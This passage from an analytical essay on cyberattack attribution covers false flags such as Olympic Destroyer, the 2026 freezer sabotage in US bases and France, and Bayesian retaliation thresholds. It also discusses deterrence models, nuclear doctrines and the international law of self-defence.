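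Investigation accounts for only part of the delay. According to the Washington Post, the CIA had concluded with high confidence by November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was behind NotPetya, three months before the announcement. Governments can also make provisional attributions sooner. US agencies called the SolarWinds intrusion "likely Russian in origin" after 23 days. Ukraine's security service correctly blamed Russia for NotPetya within four days, but an agency that blames its main enemy for every attack will often be right even when it has little evidence.

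*A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says that attribution often takes weeks or months. Analysts sometimes attribute an incident within hours, but their accuracy depends on the available data. Quick attribution is most plausible when an agency is already watching the attacker. Such monitoring would help A very little, because nobody attacked it. A's agencies might find no order to attack in B's communications and still not know whether B had given no order or they had missed it.

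Officials can sometimes rule out an attack faster than they can name an attacker, if operators know what they changed. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the US outages of November 2026 were not a state-sponsored attack and that maintenance and technical changes had caused them, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. The FBI's deputy director said that there was no indication of malicious activity and, according to CBS News, that the bureau's cyber teams had been involved from the beginning.

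### Olympic Destroyer

Investigators may also face evidence planted to mislead them. On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled the organisers' servers. Wi-Fi failed and visitors could not print tickets. Researchers named the program Olympic Destroyer and soon found that it resembled tools used by North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

The best clue linking Olympic Destroyer to North Korea was forged. Microsoft's programming tools write a hidden block of data, the Rich header, into each program to record the versions of the tools that built it. Olympic Destroyer's header exactly matched one from an earlier program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. But analysts at the security company Kaspersky found that the header listed tools from the late 1990s, while the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Microsoft released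 those tools. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program.

This exposed a forgery but did not show who was responsible. According to Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* (2019), Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, traced the infected documents used in the campaign to servers behind earlier operations against Ukrainian targets and US election systems. Russia also had a more plausible motive than North Korea, since the Olympic authorities had barred its national team over doping, while the North Korean leader's sister was a guest at the opening ceremony. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other operations.

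When attackers plant false evidence to implicate another country, an analyst can expose the forgery by finding a single inconsistent detail. But investigators know only about the forgeries that failed, because they would have attributed a successful one to the wrong country.

### Publishing, withholding and answering back

Florian Egloff, in *Public Attribution of Cyber Intrusions* (2020), distinguishes working out who was responsible from telling the public what the incident means. A government can do the first without the second. In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), Egloff and Max Smeets argue that governments deciding whether to publish an attribution face trade-offs over intelligence, allies, law and the wider political situation, and that publishing more is not always better.

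A government may publish its conclusion to warn other potential victims, justify sanctions or show that it regards the act as unacceptable. It may keep quiet because releasing the evidence would expose a spy or a tapped network, or because it has no response ready. Allies who make the accusation together give it more weight and make it harder to retaliate against any one of them, but they need time to agree, and some must accept a judgement based on intelligence they have not seen.

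Publishing an accusation also makes it harder to withdraw, because ministers who retract a public charge against a rival suffer politically, whereas a private message makes it easier for both governments to find out that they were wrong.

Accused states usually deny responsibility and ask for proof, but China has also made accusations of its own. In May 2023 the United States and its closest intelligence allies blamed Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, for intrusions into US critical infrastructure. In February 2024 US agencies said the group was preparing to disrupt that infrastructure in a crisis. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center responded with three reports that year. In the first, it linked the activity to a criminal ransomware group and accused US agencies of inventing a threat to win funding. In the third, it claimed that US spies disguise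 their own hacking as other countries' work, and cited Marble, a CIA program that WikiLeaks had published in 2017. Marble can obscure text inside malware, and its code includes sample text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi.

Marble and Olympic Destroyer both show that such a disguise is possible, but neither shows that anyone used one in this case. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December that the Americans present took as an indirect admission. The public argument still continued, and people who cannot examine the evidence have to choose which government to trust.

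### The freezers on US military bases

In a case that remains open, frozen food spoiled in late August 2026 at six or more commissaries, the grocery shops on US military bases. Fort Huachuca in Arizona told customers on 26 August that its freezer had gone into defrost mode and heated the food. Two days later, a new blog raised the possibility of sabotage. On 29 October, Reuters reported that the Pentagon was treating the failures as a suspected hack (*Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say*, The Straits Times). By then a similar attack had hit French supermarkets.

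Within a day, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials suspect Iran in series of cyberattacks on military base freezers* that officials suspected Iran, which had been at war with the United States since February. According to GeekWeek's *Iran podejrzewany o nietypowy cyberatak. Chodzi o lodówki w amerykańskich bazach*, the claim came from two people familiar with the inquiry, and investigators cautioned that their view of Iran's role could change.

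| Question | Established | Suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Freezers failed at six or more bases within days; at least one heated its food | Whether all of them failed in the same way |
| Was it an attack? | Military investigators are treating it as a possible one | Whether anybody broke in |
| How? | Nothing public | The make of the controllers and the way in |
| Who? | No public finding | Iran, according to unnamed officials |
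| Is it linked to France? | US and French investigators are in contact | Whether the same people did both |

The Defense Department has said little publicly. It was "aware of speculation" about a cyber incident, and its criminal investigators were leading a joint inquiry, according to TechRadar's *Trust us when we say it was 'spoiled'*. The Pentagon also told Reuters that a unit of Cyber Command was working with other agencies and law enforcement. *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* (Parry, 2026) noted that officials had not publicly established the cause. By 24 November, press reports had become more definite. NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (2026) reported that cybersecurity experts and US officials "believe" Iranian hackers were responsible for the failures on the bases and across Europe. That is still a statement of belief, and the same article describes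 a new inquiry into whether Iran was linked to the hacking of as many as 50 commercial ships.

An ordinary explanation for the base failures is plausible. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Suspects Cyberattack After Freezers at Six US Military Bases* points out that freezers defrost routinely, so a defrosting freezer does not prove an attack. Reuters found the six cases by searching the bases' Facebook posts and websites. The same search for August 2025 would give a rough idea of how many commissary freezers fail in a normal summer, the kind of comparison Cloudflare could make for Venezuela's route leaks. Several overnight failures within days still look odd, and the French attack shows that somebody was able and willing to carry out such an attack.

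### What France published

France has made a much firmer accusation over an attack on its own supermarkets. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a government report of 9 November, describes an attack on refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites on the night of 11 to 12 October. The intruders changed the defrost settings, food spoiled, and fires started in at least 15 places. Five French agencies, including both main intelligence services, blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They took four weeks, about as long as the FBI took to attribute the Sony hack, and gave no confidence level. The same unit was behind a wave of attacks on US industrial devices in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026).

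The report lists four pieces of evidence. The same servers had scanned other industrial equipment in a way the unit had used since April. The attackers found their targets with FOFA, a search tool the unit often uses. An outlet that spreads the unit's propaganda publicised the attack on 13 October. Investigators also found traces of Farsi on the servers. The Paris prosecutor added that some internet addresses led back to devices in Iran, according to ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks*.

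None of these clues would be enough alone. Anyone can use FOFA or type Farsi. The scanning used a standard industrial protocol on its usual port, so its value as evidence depends on details of the unit's habits that France has not published. Together, though, the clues could be strong evidence. Suppose each is three times as likely to appear if the unit did it as if somebody else did. If the clues are independent, four of them would be 81 times as likely to appear together if the unit did it. But if somebody was framing Iran, the clues would not be independent, because the same person could have planted several of them.

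Other governments and experts were more cautious. A New York Times journalist, citing three sources, wrote that US intelligence had "low confidence" that Iran was responsible for the French attack, according to Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks*. According to the same account, the United States regarded Iran as the leading suspect in the attacks elsewhere in Europe. These positions are compatible, since a government can have a leading suspect but little evidence. Microsoft had also privately linked Iran to the October attack, Reuters reported.

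Two pro-Russian hacker groups claimed responsibility on 4 November. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) found that their video contained only details already in the press, and concluded that neither their claim nor France's attribution had been independently verified. Romania had been hit in the later wave, and its cybersecurity director did not suspect a state.

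The method does little to identify the attacker. DomainTools Investigations calls the technique trivial because the controllers were reachable from the internet with default passwords, and the intruders only had to send them ordinary commands. Hackers had already attacked refrigeration at Russian and Israeli supermarkets in 2022 and at a US meat plant in 2024. Iran's motive is also clearer for some targets than for others. It had an obvious reason to harass US bases during a war, but analysts cited no clear gain from spoiling European groceries, according to RetailDetail's *La cyberattaque contre des supermarchés français était l'œuvre de l'Iran*.

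France published its finding anyway, and used it to summon Iran's ambassador, seek arrest warrants and call for European sanctions. But French officials limited the claim. When attackers tampered with cold stores at the national blood service in November, the head of France's cybersecurity agency said the method was similar but that nothing yet confirmed it was the same attacker.

The same restraint would be sensible over the US bases. If officials blame Iran for the bases because France blamed it for the supermarkets, their case can be no stronger than France's, and it is weaker if the link between the two is uncertain. Separate evidence from the bases may be hard to get, because a malicious change to a defrost setting can look like routine maintenance and some controllers keep no usable logs. On 5 November, five US agencies warned of such attacks and advised operators to record network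 traffic where controllers lack usable logs, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*, but the food had spoiled ten weeks earlier.

### Would an independent body help?

Several people have proposed that someone outside government should judge such cases. The most detailed plan is in RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), which Microsoft sponsored. It recommends a consortium of technical experts and academics that would investigate major incidents and publish its findings, along with the evidence and its level of confidence. Governments would not be members, so that no state could dismiss a finding as a rival's propaganda.

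Critics doubt that this would work. The consortium would lack the intelligence that made US officials sure about Sony, and it would need the victims' permission to examine their networks. It is often compared to international nuclear inspectors, but they have a treaty right of access. Russia or China would also see a body backed by Western companies as partisan, whatever its rules.

Kristen Eichensehr's more modest proposal in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) would require governments that accuse others to publish enough evidence for outsiders to check the charge. France partly did this, so outside analysts could at least see which clues it relied on.

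A consortium would be better suited to accidents like the one in the invented example, where a cloud provider and three vendors hold the evidence and none of it is secret intelligence. Investigators whom all four companies trusted could combine the logs and find the faulty status feed. They would probably need days, so their finding would help A and B only if neither had acted by then.

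## When does it pay to presume an attack?

Evidence about an incident only shifts the opinion an official already holds. The four French clues, if independent, would multiply the odds that the Iranian unit was guilty by 81. An investigator who initially put the chance of guilt at 1 per cent would then put it at 45 per cent, while one who started at 50 per cent would reach about 99 per cent. A government's judgement about an outage also depends on its initial suspicion, and the government must decide how sure it needs to be before it acts.

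### How likely is an attack?

The calculation starts from the base rate, the share of outages of a given kind that turn out to be attacks, before anyone looks at the evidence of the case. Each clue then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if there was an attack than if there was not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

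odds of an attack after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The figures here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that 1 in 200 large outages is hostile, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 199. The official in A's capital learns that part of the traffic came from B's territory. If this is five times as likely in an attack as in an accident, the odds rise to 5 to 199, a probability of about 2.5 per cent. Most outages with this clue are still accidents, because accidents are so much more common.

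During the stand-off, the official may think that 1 large outage in 10 is hostile. The odds are then 1 to 9, and the same clue raises them to 5 to 9, or about 36 per cent. Most of the increase from the earlier estimate comes from the official's changed view of B, and very little comes from the outage. Accidents do not become rarer in a crisis, so attacks would have to become about 22 times as frequent to justify the new base rate. The official also cannot treat the outage's timing as a further clue, because the new base rate already accounts for the stand-off.

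A second clue adds nothing if it comes from the same fault as the first. In the invented example, payments, cloud computing and freight also failed within an hour. If this too were five times likelier in an attack, and the two clues were independent, the odds of an attack would rise to 25 to 9, a probability of about 74 per cent. But the agents' move to a single region both overloaded the three services and brought the traffic from B, so the probability stays at 36 per cent. SAC's alarming numbers of June 1980 likewise all came from one fault.

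### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that B attacked. If A punishes B, it risks punishing an innocent state, at a loss of L_wrong, and the chance of that mistake is 1 − p. If A holds back, it risks leaving an attack unanswered, at a loss of L_unanswered, with probability p. Punishing B has the lower expected loss when p × L_unanswered is greater than (1 − p) × L_wrong, which rearranges to:

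p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_unanswered)

L_unanswered includes only the harm that a response would have prevented, such as further attacks. It excludes the damage from the outage itself, because A suffers that damage whether or not it responds.

If wrongly punishing B would do twice as much harm as leaving an attack unanswered, A should respond only if the probability of an attack is above two thirds. One clue in the stand-off puts that probability at 36 per cent, so A should hold back, but two independent clues raise it to 74 per cent, so A should respond. The decision then depends on whether the clues came from one fault, which A's official does not know at 15:00.

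| Loss from punishing an innocent state, compared with leaving an attack unanswered | Threshold | Independent clues needed, starting from 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% | One (36%) |
| Equal | 50% | Two (74%) |
| Twice as large | 67% | Two (74%) |
| Ten times as large | 91% | Three (93%) |

The probability in the formula has to be the probability that B did it. If A is 74 per cent sure of an attack, and 80 per cent sure that B was behind it if there was one, A should compare 59 per cent with the threshold, and should hold back after all. The threshold also depends on the response. A small probability is enough to justify calling in extra engineers, because doing so does little harm if the alarm is false, but a missile strike needs a much higher one, because hitting an innocent state could start a war.

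The economist Thomas Schelling reached the same rule for the graver decision of whether to strike first for fear of a surprise attack. In a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he compares the odds that the other side will attack with the ratio of the loss from attacking by mistake to the loss from mistakenly failing to attack.

### What waiting is worth

The formula assumes that A must choose now. Suppose instead that A can wait for evidence that will settle the question, and that an unanswered attack is a loss of 1 and a wrongful punishment a loss of 2. At a 74 per cent probability of attack, punishing B immediately has an expected loss of 0.53, from the 26 per cent chance of losing 2. Waiting for certainty would avoid that loss, so it is better than punishing immediately as long as the delay causes a loss of less than 0.53, or about half the loss from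 an unanswered attack. Waiting is worth most at the threshold, where it saves 0.67, and least when the official is already nearly sure.

Inconclusive evidence can be worth waiting for. Suppose the cloud provider reports that most of the traffic is repeated requests from paying customers, a pattern ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack. The probability of an attack then falls from 74 to 22 per cent, and an official who was ready to respond should hold back.

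The risk of waiting depends on what the attacker could do in the meantime. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war", and argued that leaders can wait if their forces can survive a first blow. A country that relies on launching its missiles within minutes must either trust a doubtful warning or risk losing the missiles. A country whose missiles are in submarines or hardened silos can check the warning first, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason to panic. Likewise, if A's fleet has a week's fuel on board, A loses little by waiting a day to find out why the tankers have stopped. If the ships are nearly empty, A is under pressure to act before anyone can explain the outage.

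### When each side fears the other

Waiting is also harder if A believes that B may strike out of fear of A. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling gives the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants a shooting, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to.

To test whether such fears feed on themselves, he gave two countries a choice between attacking and holding back. Peace is worth 1 to each. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one costs 0.5, and if both attack at once each gets 0. Each also knows that the other may attack by mistake or irrationally. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is above 50 per cent for either side, its opponent does better to attack, and since both can see this, both attack. Between calm and well-informed rivals,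 fear therefore has no effect below this limit and makes war certain above it, rather than building up gradually. The limit falls as surprise becomes more valuable. If a successful surprise attack is worth 0.9, a 10 per cent chance of a mistake is enough.

Schelling found two ways in which fear could build up gradually. One is nervousness, in which each person's fright makes him more likely to fire and so frightens the other more. The other can happen even among calm people if their warning system is imperfect. Officers who accept weaker evidence will miss fewer enemy planes but mistake more seagulls for them. If one side does this, the other has more to fear from that side's mistakes, which gives it a reason to accept weaker evidence too. Both would be safer if both demanded more evidence, but an agreement to do so would be hard to enforce because neither can reliably see what standard the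 other applies.

Schelling's argument also applies to outages, though less directly, because he was writing about all-out war, in which surprise can be decisive. If A's leaders announce that they will presume any large outage during the stand-off is hostile, B has reason to fear A's next software fault. B may then put its forces on alert whenever A's services fail, and A may take the alert as confirmation that the outage was hostile.

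### Why suspicion of one state helps another

So far A has only two suspects, B and accident. With more rivals, a government's suspicions affect how each of them behaves. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model this with one defender and several potential attackers:

1. At most one potential attacker gets an opportunity, and decides whether to use it.
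2. The defender receives a signal, which may point to the right attacker, to the wrong one or to no attack at all.
3. The defender works out how likely it is that each attacker is guilty, and punishes any whose probability is above its threshold.

This is the threshold derived above, in different notation. The defender gains y by punishing the guilty and loses an extra 1 if it punishes the innocent, so it acts when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. A potential attacker weighs its gain against the added risk of punishment from attacking, so false alarms weaken deterrence. If A often punishes B for accidents, B risks punishment even when it does not attack, and has less to lose by attacking.

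The paper's main result is that one attacker's aggression makes the others more willing to attack. Suppose there are no accidents, and a clue fits B and a third country, C, equally well. If B attacks three times as often as C, an attack with this clue is 75 per cent likely to be B's. If A punishes only when it is at least two-thirds sure, it will punish B every time and C never. C can then attack without risk, but if it starts attacking as often as B, each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty and A will punish neither. In the model, aggression settles at a single level rather than rising without end, because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others.

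The same logic explains why hackers running false flags copy notorious groups. Besides the forged North Korean clue in Olympic Destroyer, Baliga and colleagues cite a report by US and British agencies that Russian hackers had used Iranian tools to hide their origin in the Middle East. They suggest that China's reputation may protect it, because others have good reason to attack from Chinese machines. In the early 2000s, hackers took US Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software in a breach known as Titan Rain. Investigators traced it to internet addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to doubt about who was responsible.

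### When better detection weakens deterrence

A government that detects more attacks does not necessarily deter more of them. Baliga and colleagues show this with a numerical example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. Iran punishes a country only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the country is guilty.

At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and a third of Saudi attacks. Every Israeli attack it detects gives an "Israeli" signal. Half of the Saudi attacks it detects give that same signal, and the other half give a "Saudi" signal, which only Saudi attacks produce. Israel attacks at four in five opportunities and Saudi Arabia at one in two. An "Israeli" signal is therefore 76 per cent likely to come from an Israeli attack, which is just enough for Iran to respond, and a "Saudi" signal is certain to come from a Saudi attack.

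Iran's detectors then improve and catch every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones give the "Saudi" signal. When that signal appears, Saudi Arabia is now only 38 per cent likely to be guilty, so Iran stops responding to it. Saudi Arabia, no longer at risk, attacks at every opportunity. More of the "Israeli" signals now come from Saudi attacks, which lowers the probability of Israeli guilt to 62 per cent, so Iran stops punishing Israel too. Both countries end up attacking whenever they can, although Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

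A clue that is conclusive when it appears can also do harm. Suppose US analysts discover code that only North Korean hackers use, but find it in only a quarter of their attacks. When the code is missing, the analysts are more likely to think the alarm was false and less willing to retaliate. In the paper's example, this raises North Korea's attack rate from 25 to 33 per cent. These results depend on attackers knowing roughly what the defender can detect, and on numbers chosen to produce them, so they show that better detection can backfire but not how often it does.

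Fewer false alarms, by contrast, always strengthen deterrence in the model. Suppose traffic from B's territory appears in 50 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of accidents, which gives the likelihood ratio of 5 used above. If better records from AI vendors let A's officials recognise half of those accidents as accidents, the ratio becomes 10, and the same clue in the stand-off implies a 53 per cent probability of attack, up from 36. These records would protect B from false accusations but also make it riskier for B to attack. More unexplained agent failures would weaken deterrence, because each suspicious outage would be weaker evidence of an attack.

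Baliga and colleagues also argue that a defender should commit in advance to retaliating more readily after clear evidence, but not necessarily after ambiguous evidence. In one worked example, a defender without a policy retaliates half the time after a middling signal, while the best policy is to retaliate only after the strongest signal. They use this result to criticise Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory, whether or not they approved it. Under that rule, if A's officials mistook the outage for an attack, they would hold B responsible because one of A's vendors had rented servers there.

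The model leaves out a punished state's ability to hit back, which may matter most in a stand-off. This affects its more hawkish results, such as the finding that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always improves deterrence. The model treats the defender's loss from using that weapon on an innocent state as fixed, but in a real crisis the loss would include the effects of whatever that state did next.

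### When it pays to blame

A government can also know who attacked it and still say nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models an attacker and a victim that must decide whether to blame the attacker. Some attackers are vulnerable to blame because the victim can retaliate or damage their reputation. The victim gains g by blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses C by blaming one that is not vulnerable, and loses n by staying silent. If the victim cannot tell which kind it faces, it should blame the attacker when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (C − n) / (g + C). The paper's conclusion gives a different formula, but this one follows from its payoffs.

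If C is 4, g is 2 and n is 1, the threshold is 50 per cent. If public anger makes silence more harmful and raises n to 3, the threshold falls to 17 per cent, although the evidence has not changed. In the invented example, anger in A grows every hour that shops cannot take cards, so the official's superiors may become readier to blame B even if the engineers learn nothing new.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that tolerating an attack is often rational, especially if it was mild and the victim has no good response. They also find that a victim rarely gains by improving its own attribution alone, though peace could be more stable if both sides improved theirs. An accident can undo that peace if the victim mistakenly blames its rival for an outage, because the rival is then under attack itself and has to decide whether to tolerate it.

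### The uses of deniability

Plausible deniability is the ability to deny an act because others cannot prove who was responsible. Outages offer an especially good form of it, since the attacker can hide that an attack happened at all. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while, according to Baliga and colleagues, the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. European security researchers discovered the malware after it had spread to computers around the world.

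Such cases give defenders a reason to distrust ordinary explanations. The cloud provider's report of repeated requests lowered the probability of an attack from 74 to 22 per cent because an attack seemed unlikely to produce that pattern. If attackers often imitate software faults, the pattern might be only twice as likely after an accident as after an attack, and the probability would fall only to 58 per cent. The report would then do much less to clear B, even if this fault were real, so attackers who imitate faults make real ones more dangerous.

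Deniability can also help a victim that wants to avoid a war. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria in 2007, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. Edwards and colleagues think it probably knew who was responsible, but an accusation without a response would have made it look weak. Silence can also keep public anger from building, which makes it easier for leaders to do nothing. An outage is easier to explain away than a bombed building, because services often fail for ordinary reasons. If B really had attacked, A's leaders could blame a software fault, repair the damage and deal with B privately or not at all.

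This would hurt them later. B, and any other state that knew the truth, would learn that A does not respond to such attacks. Banks and ports would try to repair a fault that did not exist and leave the real weakness unfixed. Once the public found out, it would have less reason to believe the next official who blamed an outage on a software fault, even if the official was right.

A could still reassure B by announcing that the outage was an accident, even if B doubted that A believed this. In his 1960 article, Schelling saw value in telling a rival that an accident had happened and that one's own side knew it was an accident, because the rival would otherwise have to guess how that side had interpreted the event. Whatever the cause, B would learn that A was not preparing to retaliate.

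## Which doctrines allow force after an attack on infrastructure?

Governments publish doctrines, which are official statements of when they might use force. International law limits what they may do, even if a doctrine allows more. Several nuclear powers keep open the option of using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack. Their doctrines describe in some detail the kinds of attack that could lead to this, but hardly mention how sure a government must be that an attack happened.

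### The United States

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* stated that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on nuclear forces or the systems that control them and warn of attack. The list was open-ended and did not name cyberattacks, but a cyberattack that blacked out much of a country could fit. General Paul Selva, then the second most senior U.S. officer, said the idea was already in the 2010 review but "we just didn't say what we meant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

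Four years later, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) used narrower wording. It states that the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, but that they also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Its statement of policy no longer gives infrastructure as an example. Officials considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and declaring that the weapons' sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack, but rejected both because rivals were developing non-nuclear means of doing comparable damage.

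In both its 2018 and 2022 reviews, the Pentagon promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it. In 2018 it also reserved the right to adjust that promise as non-nuclear weapons developed, but the matching passage in the 2022 review does not include this reservation.

The current administration has chosen a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). In August 2026 two of the officials responsible, Elbridge Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, confirmed that the policy on when to use nuclear weapons would not change, the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports. They also said the review would recommend more limited nuclear options, because Colby doubted that a president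 would order the large ones. Two senators were still asking for details on 24 November, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*. Limited options may deter more attacks if they make a nuclear threat more believable, but they could also make a mistaken response easier to order.

### Russia

President Vladimir Putin approved new principles of nuclear deterrence in November 2024. The 2020 version, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (informal translation by CNA, 2020), allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack when "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy. The 2024 version lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus (Russian Federation, 2024).

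Russia's condition for nuclear use that comes closest to an infrastructure attack barely changed. It allows nuclear use after an adversary's actions against critically important state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The adversary need not use a weapon under this wording, so a cyber operation could qualify. A failure of card payments would not meet the condition, but a power cut at a command post might.

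Two other conditions, on missile launches and massed air attacks, require "reliable data". This is the closest any of these doctrines comes to a standard of proof, and it does not apply to attacks on infrastructure. One possible reason is that a missile warning arrives before the damage, whereas officials can see that a power station has stopped. They would still need reliable data to know whether an attack or a fault stopped it.

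Under Russia's 2024 doctrine, aggression by one member of an alliance counts as aggression by the whole alliance. If Russia wrongly blamed one NATO member for an attack, it would therefore be blaming all 32.

### NATO

Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all. NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014) extended this to cyberattacks and left the North Atlantic Council, in which every ally sits, to decide case by case whether one triggers Article 5. A 2021 communiqué, quoted by SecureWorld (2021), added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack.

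The 2021 addition lets the allies add up incidents that would each be too small on its own. This closes a gap that a patient attacker could use, but the total would also include any accident that officials wrongly blame on the same rival. After a run of outages like the one in November 2026, the allies would have to check each incident separately.

NATO allies must consult and agree by consensus before invoking Article 5, as The National Interest's *Would NATO Go to War Over a Cyberattack?* points out, and the treaty then leaves each ally to take the action it considers necessary. This process takes time, which helps if the first assessment was wrong. NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The council made that decision conditional on showing that the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed it three weeks later, after US officials presented evidence that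 NATO's secretary general called "clear and compelling". The allies could follow the same two steps after a cyberattack, but no text obliges them to, and any ally can act alone in the meantime.

### Britain, France and China

Britain stated in its 2021 *Integrated Review* that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, and was deliberately ambiguous about when and how. It promised not to use them against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserved the right to review this promise if emerging technologies could have an impact comparable to chemical or biological weapons. On conventional force, the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that a cyber operation causing widespread deaths at a nuclear reactor could be an armed attack.

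France ties its nuclear weapons to the defence of its "vital interests", which it does not define precisely. Its armed forces ministry was more specific about cyberattacks in a 2019 paper on international law, stating that one could justify self-defence if it caused substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage, for instance through critical infrastructure failures that paralysed large parts of the country. France also accepts that smaller attacks could together meet this threshold.

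China has promised since its first nuclear test, in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated this in its 2019 defence white paper. If China keeps this promise, a mistaken belief about a cyberattack could not lead to a Chinese nuclear strike, though it could still lead to a conventional one. US officials have long doubted the promise, which nobody can verify. In a 2019 submission to the United Nations, China urged caution in applying the law on the use of force to cyberspace, to keep cyberspace from becoming a battlefield.

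### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council acts. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their "scale and effects", are armed attacks. Supplying rebels with weapons, for example, could be an unlawful use of force without being an armed attack.

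The Tallinn Manual applies this test to cyber operations. It reports that its experts agreed an operation could be an armed attack if it killed people or caused significant physical damage, but disagreed about one that crashed a stock market without causing physical damage. The invented outage falls into this disputed area, because it stopped payments and freight without killing anyone or destroying anything. Even if B had ordered it, many lawyers would say that A had no right to respond with force.

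Other lawyers would accept a lower threshold for self-defense. Under the French paper, long economic paralysis might be enough. The United States holds that a state may defend itself against any unlawful use of force, however small, as the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said in 2012.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate only if it goes no further than stopping the attack requires. If A could end the traffic by blocking the servers in B, a strike on B's ships would not be necessary. A's leaders might reply that the outage was the start of a larger attack, and many governments accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen. But A's leaders would need evidence of what B was about to do, and an outage provides very little.

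The law is less clear on damage that nobody ordered. If B's own agency ran an AI agent that broke into A's power grid by mistake, most of the Tallinn experts would ignore the lack of intent and look at the effects. The International Court of Justice seems to give intent more weight, since in a later case it asked whether the attacks had been aimed specifically at the United States. If a private company in B ran the agent, B would usually be responsible only if it had instructed, directed or controlled the company's conduct.

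### Defence against an attack that never happened

Lawyers disagree about whether a state acts lawfully if it uses force in good faith and turns out to be wrong. The International Court of Justice's 2003 Oil Platforms judgment supports the stricter view that it does not. The US Navy had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine damaged a warship. The court required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible. It found the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", rejected the claim of self-defence, and called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". Iran's own claim also failed, because the court found no breach of the trade treaty on which Iran had relied.

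The court did not rule directly on honest mistakes, and some lawyers ask only whether the state's belief was reasonable when it acted. Most of the Tallinn experts applied this test to a state that misjudges whether it is under attack. Brian Egan, Koh's successor, said in 2016 that the law does not require absolute certainty about who was responsible for a cyber operation, only that states act reasonably on the information they have.

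Governments have also dealt with such mistakes without settling the legal question. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, which had been fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability.

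The table applies three views to a strike by A on B after the invented outage.

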